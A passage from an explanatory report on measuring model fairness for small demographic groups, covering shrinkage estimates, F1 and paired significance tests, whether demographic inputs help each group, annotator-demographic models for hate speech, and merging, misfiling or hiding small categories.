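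The assumed normal distribution is wrong for this group, because it implies that fewer than one group in a million would be as low as 0.55, which is five spreads below the mean. The assumption is also least plausible for small groups. A group that is rare in the test data is usually rare in the training data too, so the model may have learned it badly, while the overall mean mostly reflects the large groups. Khodak and colleagues warn that their estimates are biased towards less disparity and could lead to overly optimistic conclusions about fairness.

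Statisticians who compare hospitals have long had the same problem. *High-Dimensional Fixed Effects Profiling Models and Applications in End-Stage Kidney Disease Patients* reports that shrinkage lowers the average error over all providers but raises it for exceptionally good or bad ones, which such comparisons aim to find. In *Statistical profiling of hospital performance using acute coronary syndrome mortality*, a study of deaths from heart attacks and related conditions, the models with shrinkage were also less likely to classify a hospital as better or worse than expected.

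Raw scores have the opposite fault. In a table of 75 groups, chance alone makes a few look bad, and a group with a true score of 0.55 would be hard to tell from these. The tests above mostly report the average error over all groups, which can't show how a method handles a group whose true score is low. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), a simulation study of clinical trials, is better designed for this because it includes a subgroup for which the treatment doesn't work and reports the error, bias and coverage for that subgroup separately.

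#### What evaluators can do about it

The simplest safeguard is to publish the raw score of 0.60 from the group's own 67 people alongside the pooled score of 0.68, and to state that the group's own data have a 20% weight in the pooled score. A reader looking for possible harm can then start from the raw score and its interval.

The model should also include interaction terms, which allow a combination of attributes to differ from the sum of its parts. The error rates of Face++ in *Gender Shades* show why. If one fits only a skin type effect and a gender effect to the four groups, with equal weights, the results are:

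| | Actual error rate (%) | Without an interaction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 34.5 | 27.4 |
| Darker-skinned men | 0.7 | 7.9 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 6.0 | 13.2 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.8 | −6.4 |

The model without an interaction understates the worst error rate by 7 points and estimates a negative error rate for lighter-skinned men. Structured regression and SureMap both include interactions but shrink them as well, so they may still miss an interaction in a tiny group.

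Evidence for an interaction also depends on accounting for repeated measurements from the same person. Herlihy and colleagues analyzed 4,282 speech recordings from 105 people and found a significant interaction between race and gender when they treated the recordings as independent. When they averaged each speaker's recordings first, the separate effects of race and gender remained, but there was no longer evidence for an interaction.

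It is also worth checking how much the result depends on the assumed spread. For the example group:

| Assumed spread | Weight of own data | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

If the data can't rule out a spread of 0.10, nobody should present 0.68 as the answer. Analysts can also check whether a group's raw score is surprising under the model. The expected standard deviation of raw scores is √(0.03² + 0.06²) = 0.067, so a score of 0.60 is only 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. The check would not flag this group, even though its true score is 0.55. It works better in larger groups, where shrinkage causes less error anyway.

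Cross-validation can help choose between methods, but the held-out raw scores are noisy themselves, so a naive comparison counts their noise as part of the method's error. In a test by Kawano and colleagues with 63 categories of chatbot conversations, naive cross-validation gave an error estimate four times the true error of the method it chose. Their corrected version was off by 7%. Both versions measure error over all categories, so neither would reveal that the estimate for one small group had become much less accurate.

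Data from related groups can also be used without shrinking the scores. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) uses other groups only to learn how to predict human ratings from an automatic judge's ratings. It then corrects each group's estimate with that group's own human ratings, so a group that differs from the others gets a wider interval instead of a biased estimate.

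Emmenegger and colleagues tried borrowing data from related groups on 72 comparisons of how chatbots answer election questions when users mention their race or party, with 40 human-rated pairs of answers for each comparison. Borrowing narrowed the intervals, but it can improve on ordinary tuning only when the relationship between the two kinds of rating is curved. In a related test where the true values were known, all the methods produced intervals that contained the true value too rarely in very small samples, though turning off the tuning reduced this problem. Emmenegger and colleagues prefer borrowing to shrinkage because shrinkage can make an individual group's interval invalid, even when it lowers the average error.

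### Why F1 is harder to shrink than accuracy or recall

F1 fits these methods less well than accuracy and recall do because it is not an average over individual cases. The diabetes test did not include F1 among its six measures.

Structured regression assumes that a group's raw score is correct on average. This is true of accuracy, and of recall whenever it is defined, but F1 tends to be slightly too low in small samples. For the invented non-binary matrix with 64 labels, the bias is about 0.004, which is negligible next to the standard error of 0.068.

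The assumption that the variance is σ²/n is a bigger problem. If only 6 of the 64 labels were positive instead of 27, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, the standard error of F1 would rise to about 0.12 with no change in group size. Recall has a similar problem, but using the number of positives as n solves it. For F1, each group needs its own standard error, and the normal approximation behind it is poor in the groups that most need shrinkage.

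The overall mean can also be the wrong value to shrink a group's score towards, because F1 depends on the base rate. The toxicity model's overall F1 of 0.645 and false positive rate of 0.32 imply a recall of about 0.66. If transgender annotators really called 82% of their comments toxic, as estimated earlier, a model with the same recall and false positive rate for them would have an F1 of 0.76. Shrinking their score towards 0.645 would make the estimate too low.

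It makes more sense to shrink recall and the false positive rate separately, then compute F1 from the results and the group's own base rate. To get an interval for F1, one can draw many plausible values of all three and compute F1 for each draw. The base rate of a small group is uncertain too, so holding it fixed would make the interval too narrow.

Prediction-powered inference also has to estimate F1 indirectly. The shares of a group's cases that are true positives, false positives and false negatives are averages, so one can estimate each with the help of a judge and put the estimates into the formula for F1. The judge has to supply the true label of each case, not just say whether the classifier was right, because the classifier is right in both true positives and true negatives.

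## Testing whether a demographic feature helps each group

Comparing groups shows whether a model serves them equally well. When a model takes gender or education as an input, there is a second question: does each group get better predictions because the model has that information? The two questions can have different answers, as these invented accuracies show:

| | Without the attribute | With the attribute |
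|---|---|---|
| Example 1, group A | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Example 1, group B | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Example 2, group A | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Example 2, group B | 0.65 | 0.75 |

In the first example, both groups benefit from the attribute, although the gap between them doubles. In the second, the gap disappears, but group A would have been better off without the attribute. Detecting these effects requires a group-blind model trained in the same way and tested on the same people, because one model's scores don't show how each group would have fared without the attribute.

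### Comparing two models on the same people

Suppose a group-aware and a group-blind model both predict the 64 hate speech labels from non-binary annotators. The group-aware model has the invented confusion matrix from the section on sampling error, with 48 correct predictions, and the group-blind model gets 43 right:

| | Blind model right | Blind model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Aware model right | 41 | 7 |
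| Aware model wrong | 2 | 14 |

McNemar's test uses only the nine labels that exactly one of the models got right. If neither model is better, each of these labels is equally likely to favor either one. A split at least as uneven as 7 to 2 would then occur by chance about 18% of the time, so the 8-percentage-point difference in accuracy is not significant. A split of 8 to 1 would be significant (p = 0.04). With five or fewer such labels, no result can be significant, because even a split of 5 to 0 has a p-value of 0.06.

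The other 55 labels don't help show which model is better. If many of them are hard, both models score lower by the same amount, and the difference between their scores doesn't change. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is therefore 0.046 when both models are tested on the same 64 labels, compared with 0.080 when they are tested on two separate samples of 64. Separate samples would have to be about three times as large to give the same standard error, and larger still if the models agreed more often.

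Detecting a modest gain still takes a lot of data. If both models are scored on the same labels and disagree on 15% of them, a test needs about 470 independent labels to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain in accuracy. If the models are scored on separate samples and have accuracies of 0.70 and 0.75, the test needs about 1,250 labels for each model.

McNemar's test doesn't work for F1, because finding one more hateful text changes F1 by a different amount than avoiding one false alarm. The paired bootstrap, which does work for F1, resamples annotators as described in the section on sampling error, computes both models' F1 on each resample, and subtracts one from the other. The middle 95% of these differences is the 95% confidence interval for the difference in F1.

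Suppose three of the seven labels that only the aware model got right are "hateful", and one of the two that only the blind model got right is "hateful". F1 is then 0.71 for the aware model and 0.63 for the blind one. If the labels are independent, the 95% interval for the difference in F1 is about −0.02 to 0.19. Resampling separately for each model would ignore the pairing and give a wider interval, about −0.12 to 0.28.

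Resampling annotators instead of individual labels also accounts for the clustering of labels by annotator, which McNemar's test does not. Both methods treat the two trained models as fixed, so supporting a claim about the attribute itself requires training each model several times.

### Conditions for the fair use of an attribute

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, propose two conditions that a group-aware model should meet. Write R_g for the error rate in group g, h₀ for the group-blind model, and h_g for the group-aware model when someone tells it that a person belongs to group g. The conditions are:

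- R_g(h₀) − R_g(h_g) ≥ 0 for every group g. The group-aware model is at least as accurate for the group as the group-blind one.
- R_g(h_g′) − R_g(h_g) ≥ 0 for every group g and every other group g′. No group would get better predictions by reporting a different group.

Developers can check the second condition by running the group-aware model on women's data with "man" as the input and seeing whether the error rate falls. If both conditions hold, people can expect the most accurate predictions when they report their true group, though some may still withhold it because the gain is too small. Developers need to train only one extra model, but the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of groups. Six groups require 6 comparisons for the first condition and 30 for the second, so the tests need a correction for multiple comparisons, such as Bonferroni.

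An auditor can either assume that the attribute does no harm and look for evidence of harm, or assume that it doesn't help and require evidence of a gain. The paper's text describes the first test, but its formula is for the second. Requiring evidence of a gain makes more sense for sensitive information. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that developers may prefer not to ask for something like HIV status unless it demonstrably improves predictions.

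The conditions apply to error rates, and F1 can fall even when the error rate falls. In the label-shift simulation described earlier, using group membership made predictions more accurate in both groups but slightly lowered F1 in the group with the lower base rate.

#### How one-hot encoding can harm a group

One-hot encoding gives the model a separate 0-or-1 input for each attribute value. A linear model then learns one weight for "young", one for "female" and so on, and adds them up. This goes wrong when a combination of attributes differs from the sum of its parts. Suriyakumar and colleagues construct an extreme example, in which everyone in a group has the same true label:

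| Group | People | True label | Errors, blind model | Errors, one-hot model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 24 | Negative | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | Positive | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | Positive | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 27 | Negative | 0 | 0 |

The blind model predicts "negative" for everyone and makes 50 errors. The one-hot model makes 24, all on young women. To classify the other three groups correctly, it needs a negative score for older men, a weight for "young" large enough to make young men's score positive, and a weight for "female" large enough to make older women's score positive. Young women get both weights, so their score has to be positive too.

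A separate input for each combination of attributes solves this problem, but it isn't enough if a group also needs different weights for the other features, for example because a symptom means something different in older patients. Training a separate model for each group allows those weights to differ, but each model then has less data to learn from.

Choosing a model by its overall score can also favor one group. In another of their examples, a group-blind model makes 20 errors in each of two groups. One group-aware model makes 20 errors in the first group and 5 in the second, and another makes 10 and 20. A developer would normally choose the 25-error model over the 30-error one, and the first group would gain nothing from sharing its data.

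#### Results on clinical data

The sleep apnea model from the introduction uses sex and age group. These are its error rates on the training data:

| Group | People | Blind model (%) | Aware model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1 | 26.8 |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9 | 26.7 |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3 | 29.1 |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4 | 15.2 |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3 | 21.9 |
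| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0 | 8.2 |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4 | 19.4 |

Men under 30 and women over 60 do worse with the group-aware model, by 2.8% and 2.6% respectively. But those differences amount to only one or two of the 49 men and about three of the 123 women. Suriyakumar and colleagues report the same effects on test data, but the test set was a fifth of the data, which would leave about ten men under 30.

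They repeated the comparison on six clinical datasets with three types of model and three ways of using the group attributes. With logistic regression and one-hot encoding, which they call the standard approach, they report that at least one group had a significantly higher error rate on four of the six datasets, though their table of results seems to show five. The tests used a 10% significance level, so some of these findings could be false alarms.

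Here is the change in accuracy on test data for three of the datasets, in percentage points, compared with a group-blind logistic regression:

| Dataset | Patients | One-hot: overall | One-hot: worst group | Separate models: overall | Separate models: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 181 | −1.3 | −6.8 | +2.6 | −8.4 |
| Sleep apnea | 1,152 | −1.0 | −9.6 | +7.0 | −7.8 |
| Mortality | 25,366 | −0.2 | −2.5 | +3.2 | −0.6 |

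Separate models improved overall accuracy on these datasets, but one-hot encoding didn't. On the largest dataset, they did so with little harm to any group. But a large dataset can still contain a very small group. In data on 7,797 patients, grouped by age and HIV status, separate models raised one group's error rate by 23 points.

In a case study of 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury, adding sex and race to a model that predicted death improved overall accuracy by 1.4 points but made predictions worse by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men in the "other" race category. Men in that category would have had a 5.6-point lower error rate if they had reported any other race. The study's simplest remedy is to use the model without sex and race for the groups that those attributes harm. Developers should choose each group's model on one set of patients and measure the benefit on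 another, since the model that looks best for a small group may do so only by chance.

A similar problem exists for treatments. *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* (2026) tests whether choosing an intervention for each person works better than giving everyone the single best one, and warns that personalizing can work worse in practice.

### When nobody can verify a gain for every group

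With k yes/no attributes there are 2^k groups, so each additional attribute halves the average number of people per group. *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction* (Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues, 2022) examines how many attributes a model can use before no test can reliably show that all groups benefit.

Their auditor has to decide whether at least one group does worse with the attributes or every group gains at least ε in accuracy. The probability of error, Pₑ, is the average of the probability of approving a model that harms a group and the probability of rejecting one that helps every group. An auditor who decides by tossing a coin has a Pₑ of 0.5.

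"On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction" found that even with data on all 8 billion people in the world, no test can reliably verify a gain of one percentage point in every group once a model uses 19 or more attributes. With 50,000 cases, the limit is three attributes. The paper's formula gives a minimum error of 0.97 for 19 attributes. That can't be right if the error is the average of the test's two error probabilities, because a coin toss would achieve an average of 0.5. The formula appears to bound the sum of the two probabilities instead.

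Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, extended the result to groups of unequal size and to models that predict a number, and their bound never exceeds 0.5. For classification with equal groups, it is

Pₑ ≥ ½ × (1 − √((1+ε²)^m − 1) / (2√d))

where d = 2^k is the number of groups, N is the number of test cases, m = N/d is the number of cases per group, and ε is the smallest gain that the auditor wants to verify. The bound holds for the best possible test in the least favorable situation. To derive it, they compare a world in which the attributes make no difference with one in which they change accuracy by ε in a single group, without the auditor knowing which. With more groups, there are more places where the change could be, and with fewer people in each, there is less evidence of it.

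For N = 10,000, k = 3 and ε = 0.01, there are 8 groups of 1,250 people. Then 1.0001 to the power of 1,250 is 1.133, the square root of 0.133 is 0.365, and dividing by 2√8 = 5.66 gives 0.065. So Pₑ is at least ½ × (1 − 0.065) = 0.47, hardly better than a coin toss. The other values for 10,000 cases are:

| Attributes (k) | Groups (d) | Cases per group (m) | Minimum Pₑ, ε = 0.01 | Minimum Pₑ, ε = 0.05 | Minimum Pₑ, ε = 0.01, models disagree on 10% of cases |
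|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5,000 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2,500 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,250 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 625 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

A 0 means only that the bound doesn't rule out a reliable test. To get the minimum error down to 0.25 for a gain of one point, the auditor would need at least 11,000 cases per group with one attribute and 22,000 with three.

The last column is there because the formula assumes the worst case for a paired comparison, in which the two models' predictions differ on every case. Cornelis and colleagues also prove a general version, which replaces ε² with ε²/q when the predictions differ on a share q of the cases. Two models that differ only in one input will usually give the same prediction on most cases, so the simple formula is often too pessimistic. Even so, with three or four attributes, 10,000 cases are too few to verify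 a gain of one point.

Cornelis and colleagues also applied the bound to a model that predicts whether patients will stay in intensive care for more than three days. Adding age group and race improved accuracy by 0.26 points among 13,337 test patients, but lowered it by 2.2 points for the 696 non-white patients aged 18 to 45. The minimum error in testing for a gain of 0.2 points in every group was above 0.40, so they conclude that a developer would probably keep the model without these features. A large harm to one group is easier to detect than small gains in every group, but the 2.2-point drop is a net increase of only 15 misclassified patients. If the two models disagreed on 70 of the 696, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.07.

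Zhang and Çöltekin's hate speech table has eight education levels, seven political positions, six age groups, five income ranges, three genders, and two categories each for race and sexuality. That makes 20,160 possible combinations, and the test set has only 2,263 annotators. These are too few to check whether a demographic feature helps each combination, so any test has to use broad groups such as "non-binary".

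### What the two non-binary scores show

On the 64 non-binary labels, Socio Multi-Hot, which codes demographics in one-hot style, has an F1 of 0.596. Socio Embedding, which uses a language model to turn the same attributes into vectors, has an F1 of 0.744. A few labels could produce this difference. If 27 of the 64 labels are "hateful", a model that finds 14 of them and wrongly flags 6 others would score 0.596, and one that finds 20 and wrongly flags 7 would score about 0.74.

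These two models could differ on as few as seven labels, which is the case most favorable to a real difference. The 95% interval for the gap would then run from about 0.02 to 0.27 if the labels were independent, but it would include zero with the clustering assumed earlier. This row also stands out partly because its gap is one of the largest in the table.

The scores are therefore weak evidence that text embeddings work better for non-binary annotators. On toxicity the difference has the same direction but is smaller (0.663 and 0.706). Text embeddings could plausibly work better because they already relate the word "non-binary" to other words, whereas the model otherwise has to learn that input from roughly 140 training labels. But the failure in the example with young women applies to linear models, and Zhang and Çöltekin use neural networks with hidden layers, which can learn combinations,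 at least with enough data.

The gap can't show whether knowing an annotator's gender helps, because both models use it. Comparing them with the group-blind models can't show this either, because those models differ in more than the missing demographics. Simple Model learns the majority label of each text, not the individual labels. Multi-Task learns individual labels, but with a separate output layer for each annotator, which often has 20 or fewer labels to train on. A fair comparison would keep the architecture and individual labels the same and remove only the demographics.

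The overall F1 scores depend heavily on which language model encodes the text:

| Task and text encoder | Simple Model | Socio Multi-Hot | Socio Embedding | Socio Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Sentence-BERT | 0.415 | 0.687 | 0.699 | 0.725 |
| Hate speech, BERT | 0.698 | 0.692 | 0.679 | 0.708 |
| Hate speech, RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.668 | 0.696 | 0.710 |
| Toxicity, Sentence-BERT | 0.486 | 0.616 | 0.628 | 0.645 |
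| Toxicity, BERT | 0.593 | 0.601 | 0.595 | 0.629 |
| Toxicity, RoBERTa | 0.613 | 0.621 | 0.625 | 0.645 |

Zhang and Çöltekin's claim that models with demographics consistently outperform text-only models holds for Sentence-BERT, the encoder in their main results, but not for the other two encoders. With those, the text-only Simple Model beats two of the three group-aware models on hate speech, even though it was trained on majority labels. The evidence for using demographics is stronger on toxicity, where Socio Contrastive beats it by about 0.03 with both encoders.

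### Do the models learn about groups or about individuals?

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of the same toxicity data, found no benefit from demographics. It used 111,780 labels from 5,002 annotators. The baseline model has a separate output layer for each annotator, like Multi-Task. A second model adds a layer for each group, so that all women, for example, share one. A third has the same extra layers but assigns annotators to groups at random, which shows whether any improvement comes from the demographics or just from the larger network.

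They measured macro F1 in three rounds of four-fold cross-validation and compared the models within each group with a paired bootstrap. These are some of the results, with standard deviations:

| Group | Annotators | Baseline | Real groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2,450 | 62.2 ± 0.5 | 62.3 ± 1.2 | 62.4 ± 0.9 |
| Men | 2,116 | 68.0 ± 0.5 | 67.7 ± 0.5 | 67.6 ± 0.5 |
| Non-binary | 23 | 56.3 ± 6.0 | 56.8 ± 7.2 | 58.0 ± 7.5 |
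| Doctoral degree | 51 | 61.9 ± 3.8 | 63.8 ± 5.0 | 63.3 ± 3.7 |

The results suggest that using gender in this way has little or no benefit for women and men, but they are too noisy to rule out a gain or loss of several points for non-binary annotators and people with doctorates.

Zhang and Çöltekin say the null result occurred because the separate output layers have too few labels per annotator to learn meaningful patterns. They also think combinations of attributes are more informative than the single attributes used in the 2023 study, a possibility that Orlikowski and colleagues had also raised. The first explanation is less convincing, because the group average should be especially useful when there is little data on each person, although in this design it still has to pass through each annotator's poorly trained output layer.

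The two studies' comparisons also measure different things. The 2023 baseline already has information about each annotator, so the comparison shows whether group membership adds anything beyond that. Zhang and Çöltekin's models have no annotator identifiers, so demographics may partly substitute for them.

A third study supports this interpretation. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators on five tasks, such as rating how polite an email is. The model received either the text alone or the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, an ID number for the annotator, or both. They trained each version with 30 random seeds.

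When the same annotators were in the training and test sets, demographics improved predictions a little and annotator ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID numbers made no substantial difference. When the test set had only new annotators, the gain from demographics was negligible.

They then split the annotators by how common their combination of attributes was. Most of the gain came from people whose combination was unique in the test set, and people with common combinations saw no consistent gain. The model had apparently learned to recognize individuals by their demographics, much as it would by an ID number.

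The same could be happening in Zhang and Çöltekin's models, which use more attributes, so more annotators will have a unique combination. Zhang and Çöltekin also split the data by text, so the same annotator can appear in both the training and test sets. According to their counts, all but one of the hate speech test annotators were also in the training set, as were about two thirds of the toxicity test annotators. Recognizing individuals is useful if the model will only ever predict these people's judgments, but it doesn't help predict the judgments of a non-binary person who isn't in the training data.

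They do present evidence that the models learn about groups. Among the annotator vectors that Socio Contrastive learns, nearest neighbors share an education level 2.6 times as often as chance would predict on hate speech, and 2.9 times as often on toxicity. But the model computes these vectors from the annotators' attributes, so people with similar attributes would tend to have similar vectors even if education had no effect on their judgments.

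Two experiments could settle whether a model learns from annotators' demographics or uses them to identify individuals. The first is to test the model on new annotators. Cai and Zafarani did this in 2026 with the hate speech corpus and found a clear gain from demographics in only one of four settings. The second is to give each annotator someone else's full set of attributes and keep it fixed throughout training and testing. If the model does just as well with these false profiles, it is using them to identify individuals.

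The evidence is mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while ID numbers made them worse than predictions from the text alone.

#### Demographic prompts

Researchers can also skip training, describe the annotator in a prompt, for instance as a woman in her forties with a college degree, and ask a language model how this person would rate the text. Orlikowski and colleagues tried this with Llama 3. Adding demographics to the prompt sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and the model predicted individual ratings poorly. On most of the tasks, even a model trained on the texts alone did better.

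Llama 3 dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current models, which may reflect average differences between groups more accurately. But people within a group would still disagree, and the same prompt gives two people with the same profile the same prediction. Training on people's answers doesn't guarantee reliable results for subgroups either. For example, Choi and colleagues' survey simulation had a wide interval for conservatives.

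## Small categories: merging, leaving out, or collecting more data

Researchers with 64 labels for a group can give it its own row in the table, merge it with another group, leave it out of the table, or recruit more people.

### Merging

A merged group has more cases, so its score has a narrower interval, but the score mostly reflects the larger group. The merged F1 is an average of the groups' F1 scores, weighted by each group's 2TP+FP+FN. For example, if the 250 toxicity labels from people with doctorates were merged with the 2,436 from people with master's degrees, the new "postgraduate degree" row would have an F1 of about 0.72. This is close to the 0.738 for master's degrees alone, because the doctorate holders' 0.525 would have a weight of less than 8%.

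This merge is still defensible because education levels have an order, these two levels are adjacent, and readers understand who counts as having a postgraduate degree. Non-binary people and people who chose "prefer not to say" have no such connection, so merging them creates a category that doesn't correspond to any real group. Those who decline to answer may be women or men who value their privacy, or non-binary people who don't trust the researchers.

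Here is an invented example in which the model's recall for everyone else is 0.75:

| Group | Positives | Found by the model | Recall | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | 40 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.40 to 0.69 |
| Prefer not to say | 40 | 38 | 0.95 | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Merged | 80 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.83 |

The merged row makes it look as if the model works equally well for everybody. In the separate rows, both intervals exclude 0.75, so the data were sufficient to show a problem for non-binary people that merging hid. The merged score also depends on the mix of the two groups. If the next test set has three positives from the undisclosed group for every one from the non-binary group, merged recall will rise to 0.85 with no change in the model.

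Merging is still common. In the diabetes data from the section on related groups, 8 of the 32 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity have fewer than 10 patients. Herlihy and colleagues note that evaluators usually drop such groups or merge them into an "other" category, and so may miss harms that mainly affect these groups.

It is best to decide which categories to merge before seeing the scores, based on what the categories mean. Otherwise a developer can hide a group's bad score by merging that group with a higher-scoring one. Testing whether two groups differ before merging them offers little protection, because a test on small groups will rarely find a difference.

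### The "unknown gender" students

*Fairness Theatre* gives an example of a catch-all category in a study of 168,550 records of students starting at a public college in Ontario. The study's model predicts at enrollment whether a student will complete the program in time, so that advisors can contact those who might not. The "unknown gender" category in the college's data combined students with non-binary identities, those who had chosen "other" or "prefer not to say", and those with no recorded gender. It had 154 students, or 0.09% of the data, and 42 of them were in the test set.

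The researchers tried six methods that adjust a model's predictions to make them fairer. "Positive" here means that the model expects the student to succeed, so a false positive is a struggling student whom no advisor contacts. The published rates imply that 18 of the 42 students succeeded and 24 did not, which gives these counts:

| Method | What it does | Successful students recognized (of 18) | Struggling students missed (of 24) |
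|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | | 12 | 7 |
| Decoupled Classifiers | Refits the risk scores separately for each group | 12 | 7 |
| Bias Mitigation | Corrects predictions in the smallest group that seem to depend on gender | 12 | 7 |
| GetFair | Picks one new threshold for all students | 13 | 10 |
| Reject Option | Changes borderline predictions in favor of the smallest group | 13 | 10 |
| GBCP | Sets thresholds so that about half of each group gets a positive prediction | 13 | 8 |
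| MBS | Flips predictions until recall is nearly equal across groups | 18 | 16 |

Two methods changed nothing for this group. Three others raised recall from 0.67 to 0.72, a difference of one student. MBS reached perfect recall by predicting success for nearly everyone, so two thirds of the struggling students would get no help.

The researchers conclude that no method served these students better. They also criticize two of their own implementations, which help the smallest group on the assumption that it is the disadvantaged one. This held for gender, where the smallest group got the fewest positive predictions. But international students, a minority, already got more positive predictions than domestic students, and both methods widened that gap. The researchers recommend letting students define their own identity categories and contest how the college classifies them.

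The low recall is probably not just noise, because its interval runs from 0.43 to 0.88, below the recall of 0.93 for men and 0.97 for women. But the unadjusted model does not necessarily perform worst for this group. It missed 29% of the struggling students with unknown gender, compared with 41% of struggling men and 56% of struggling women, and the researchers consider missing a struggling student the more insidious error.

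Base rates could explain both results. The published rates imply that 43% of the unknown-gender students succeeded, compared with about 69% of men and 78% of women. The model receives gender as an input, so a lower base rate would lower both recall and the false positive rate, as in the label-shift simulation described earlier. These data do not show whether the low success rate comes from non-binary students or from students with incomplete records.

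### Errors in the recorded category

Even a sensible category can include people who don't belong in it. *A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) surveyed 1,060 US adults on how masculine or feminine chatbots seemed to them, and compared the gender they reported with the records of Prolific, the platform that recruited them. The two sources differed for 34 of the 1,047 people with a Prolific record. Of those 34, 24 had chosen neither "male" nor "female" in the survey. The other 10, about 1% of the men and women, were listed as male in one source and female in the other.

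The 24 mismatches aren't necessarily errors, because Prolific recorded sex and the survey asked about gender identity. But only 25 participants chose neither "male" nor "female" in the survey, so a researcher who relied on Prolific's records would have had almost nobody in that group.

Errors in the other direction can swamp a small group. Suppose a test set has 10,000 people, 50 of whom are non-binary, and the model's accuracy is 0.50 for them and 0.75 for everyone else. Some women and men end up in the non-binary category, for instance because they clicked on the wrong option:

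| Share of women and men misfiled | Misfiled people | Truly non-binary share of the category | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 83% | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 50% | 0.62 |
| 1% | 100 | 33% | 0.67 |

An error rate of 0.5% is low for a survey question, but here it halves the measured gap. The arithmetic is the same as for precision at a low base rate. By contrast, misfiling all 50 non-binary people as women or men would lower the majority's accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points. A larger test set doesn't correct the measured gap, because the number of misfiled people grows with it and the interval narrows around the wrong value.

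#### Correcting for uncertain membership

Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, studied a related problem, in which the evaluator has only a probability that each person belongs to a group. US health researchers often estimate race and ethnicity this way, from surnames and neighborhoods. Each person counts towards each group in proportion to their probability of belonging to it. To calculate a group's false negative rate, the evaluator adds up these probabilities for the missed positives and divides by the sum for all positives.

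If the probabilities are wrong, this estimate is biased by

((1−w) × v × ε − w × (1−v) × ε′) / s

Here w is the group's estimated false negative rate, v is the rate for everyone, and s is the group's true share of the positives. The average error in the probabilities is ε among the positives the model missed and ε′ among those it found.

Suppose w is 0.30, v is 0.25, ε is half a percentage point and ε′ is zero. The bias is 0.002 if the group makes up half of the positives, but 0.09 if it makes up 1% of them, because the same error is divided by a much smaller share. If ε and ε′ are equal, the formula reduces to ε(v−w)/s. When the probabilities are too high on average, as they are when the category includes too many outsiders, the bias pulls the group's rate towards the overall rate.

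Nobody can calculate ε and ε′ without knowing people's true groups, so Wastvedt and colleagues propose a sensitivity analysis. The evaluator chooses a plausible range for both, takes an estimate of s from outside data, corrects the score at the extremes of the range and uses the bootstrap to add the sampling error. The resulting interval is wider because it includes both the uncertainty about ε and ε′ and the sampling error.

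In their simulations, sampling error was usually larger than this bias, and they expect the same for very small groups. This is reasonable when a group has only a few dozen cases. But the simulated group made up about 47% of the population, and the formula shows that the bias can be much larger for a group that makes up 1%. With 100,000 cases, such a group would have 1,000 members and a fairly small sampling error, so the bias could easily be larger than the sampling error.

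The probabilities are also least accurate for small groups. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the surname method scores 0.93 to 0.95 for the four largest US racial and ethnic groups, but 0.77 for multiracial people and 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives. There is probably no useful equivalent for non-binary people, since surnames and addresses provide almost no information about gender identity.

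A simpler remedy is to ask everyone in the small category to confirm their answer. With 100 people this takes little work, and it removes most of the majority-group members who were recorded there by mistake. It doesn't find the non-binary people who are recorded as women or men.

### Leaving groups out

Many evaluators set a minimum count and publish no score for groups below it. For example, *Fairness Theatre* advises caution below 100 people. A minimum works better if it applies to the metric's denominator. A group of 100 people with five positives passes a minimum of 100, but its recall is nearly worthless because it is calculated from only those five.

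Fadaei and colleagues had 15 non-binary, three genderfluid and one agender participant. They considered it irresponsible to plot these 19 people's ratings next to those of 585 women and 450 men, but they described the participants' written explanations for their ratings. A group left out of a chart can still be covered in the text.

#### Privacy

A small group's scores can reveal facts about its members. If a hospital's table shows two non-binary patients and a base rate of 100%, anyone who knows them learns that both had to return to hospital. Removing the row does not help if the table still has the counts for all patients, for women and for men, because a reader can work out the missing row by subtraction. The hospital would also have to hide a second row or the total.

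Publishing rates without counts isn't safe either. *Fairness Theatre* does not list how many unknown-gender students succeeded, but readers can calculate it from the group's recall (0.667), false positive rate (0.292) and size (42).

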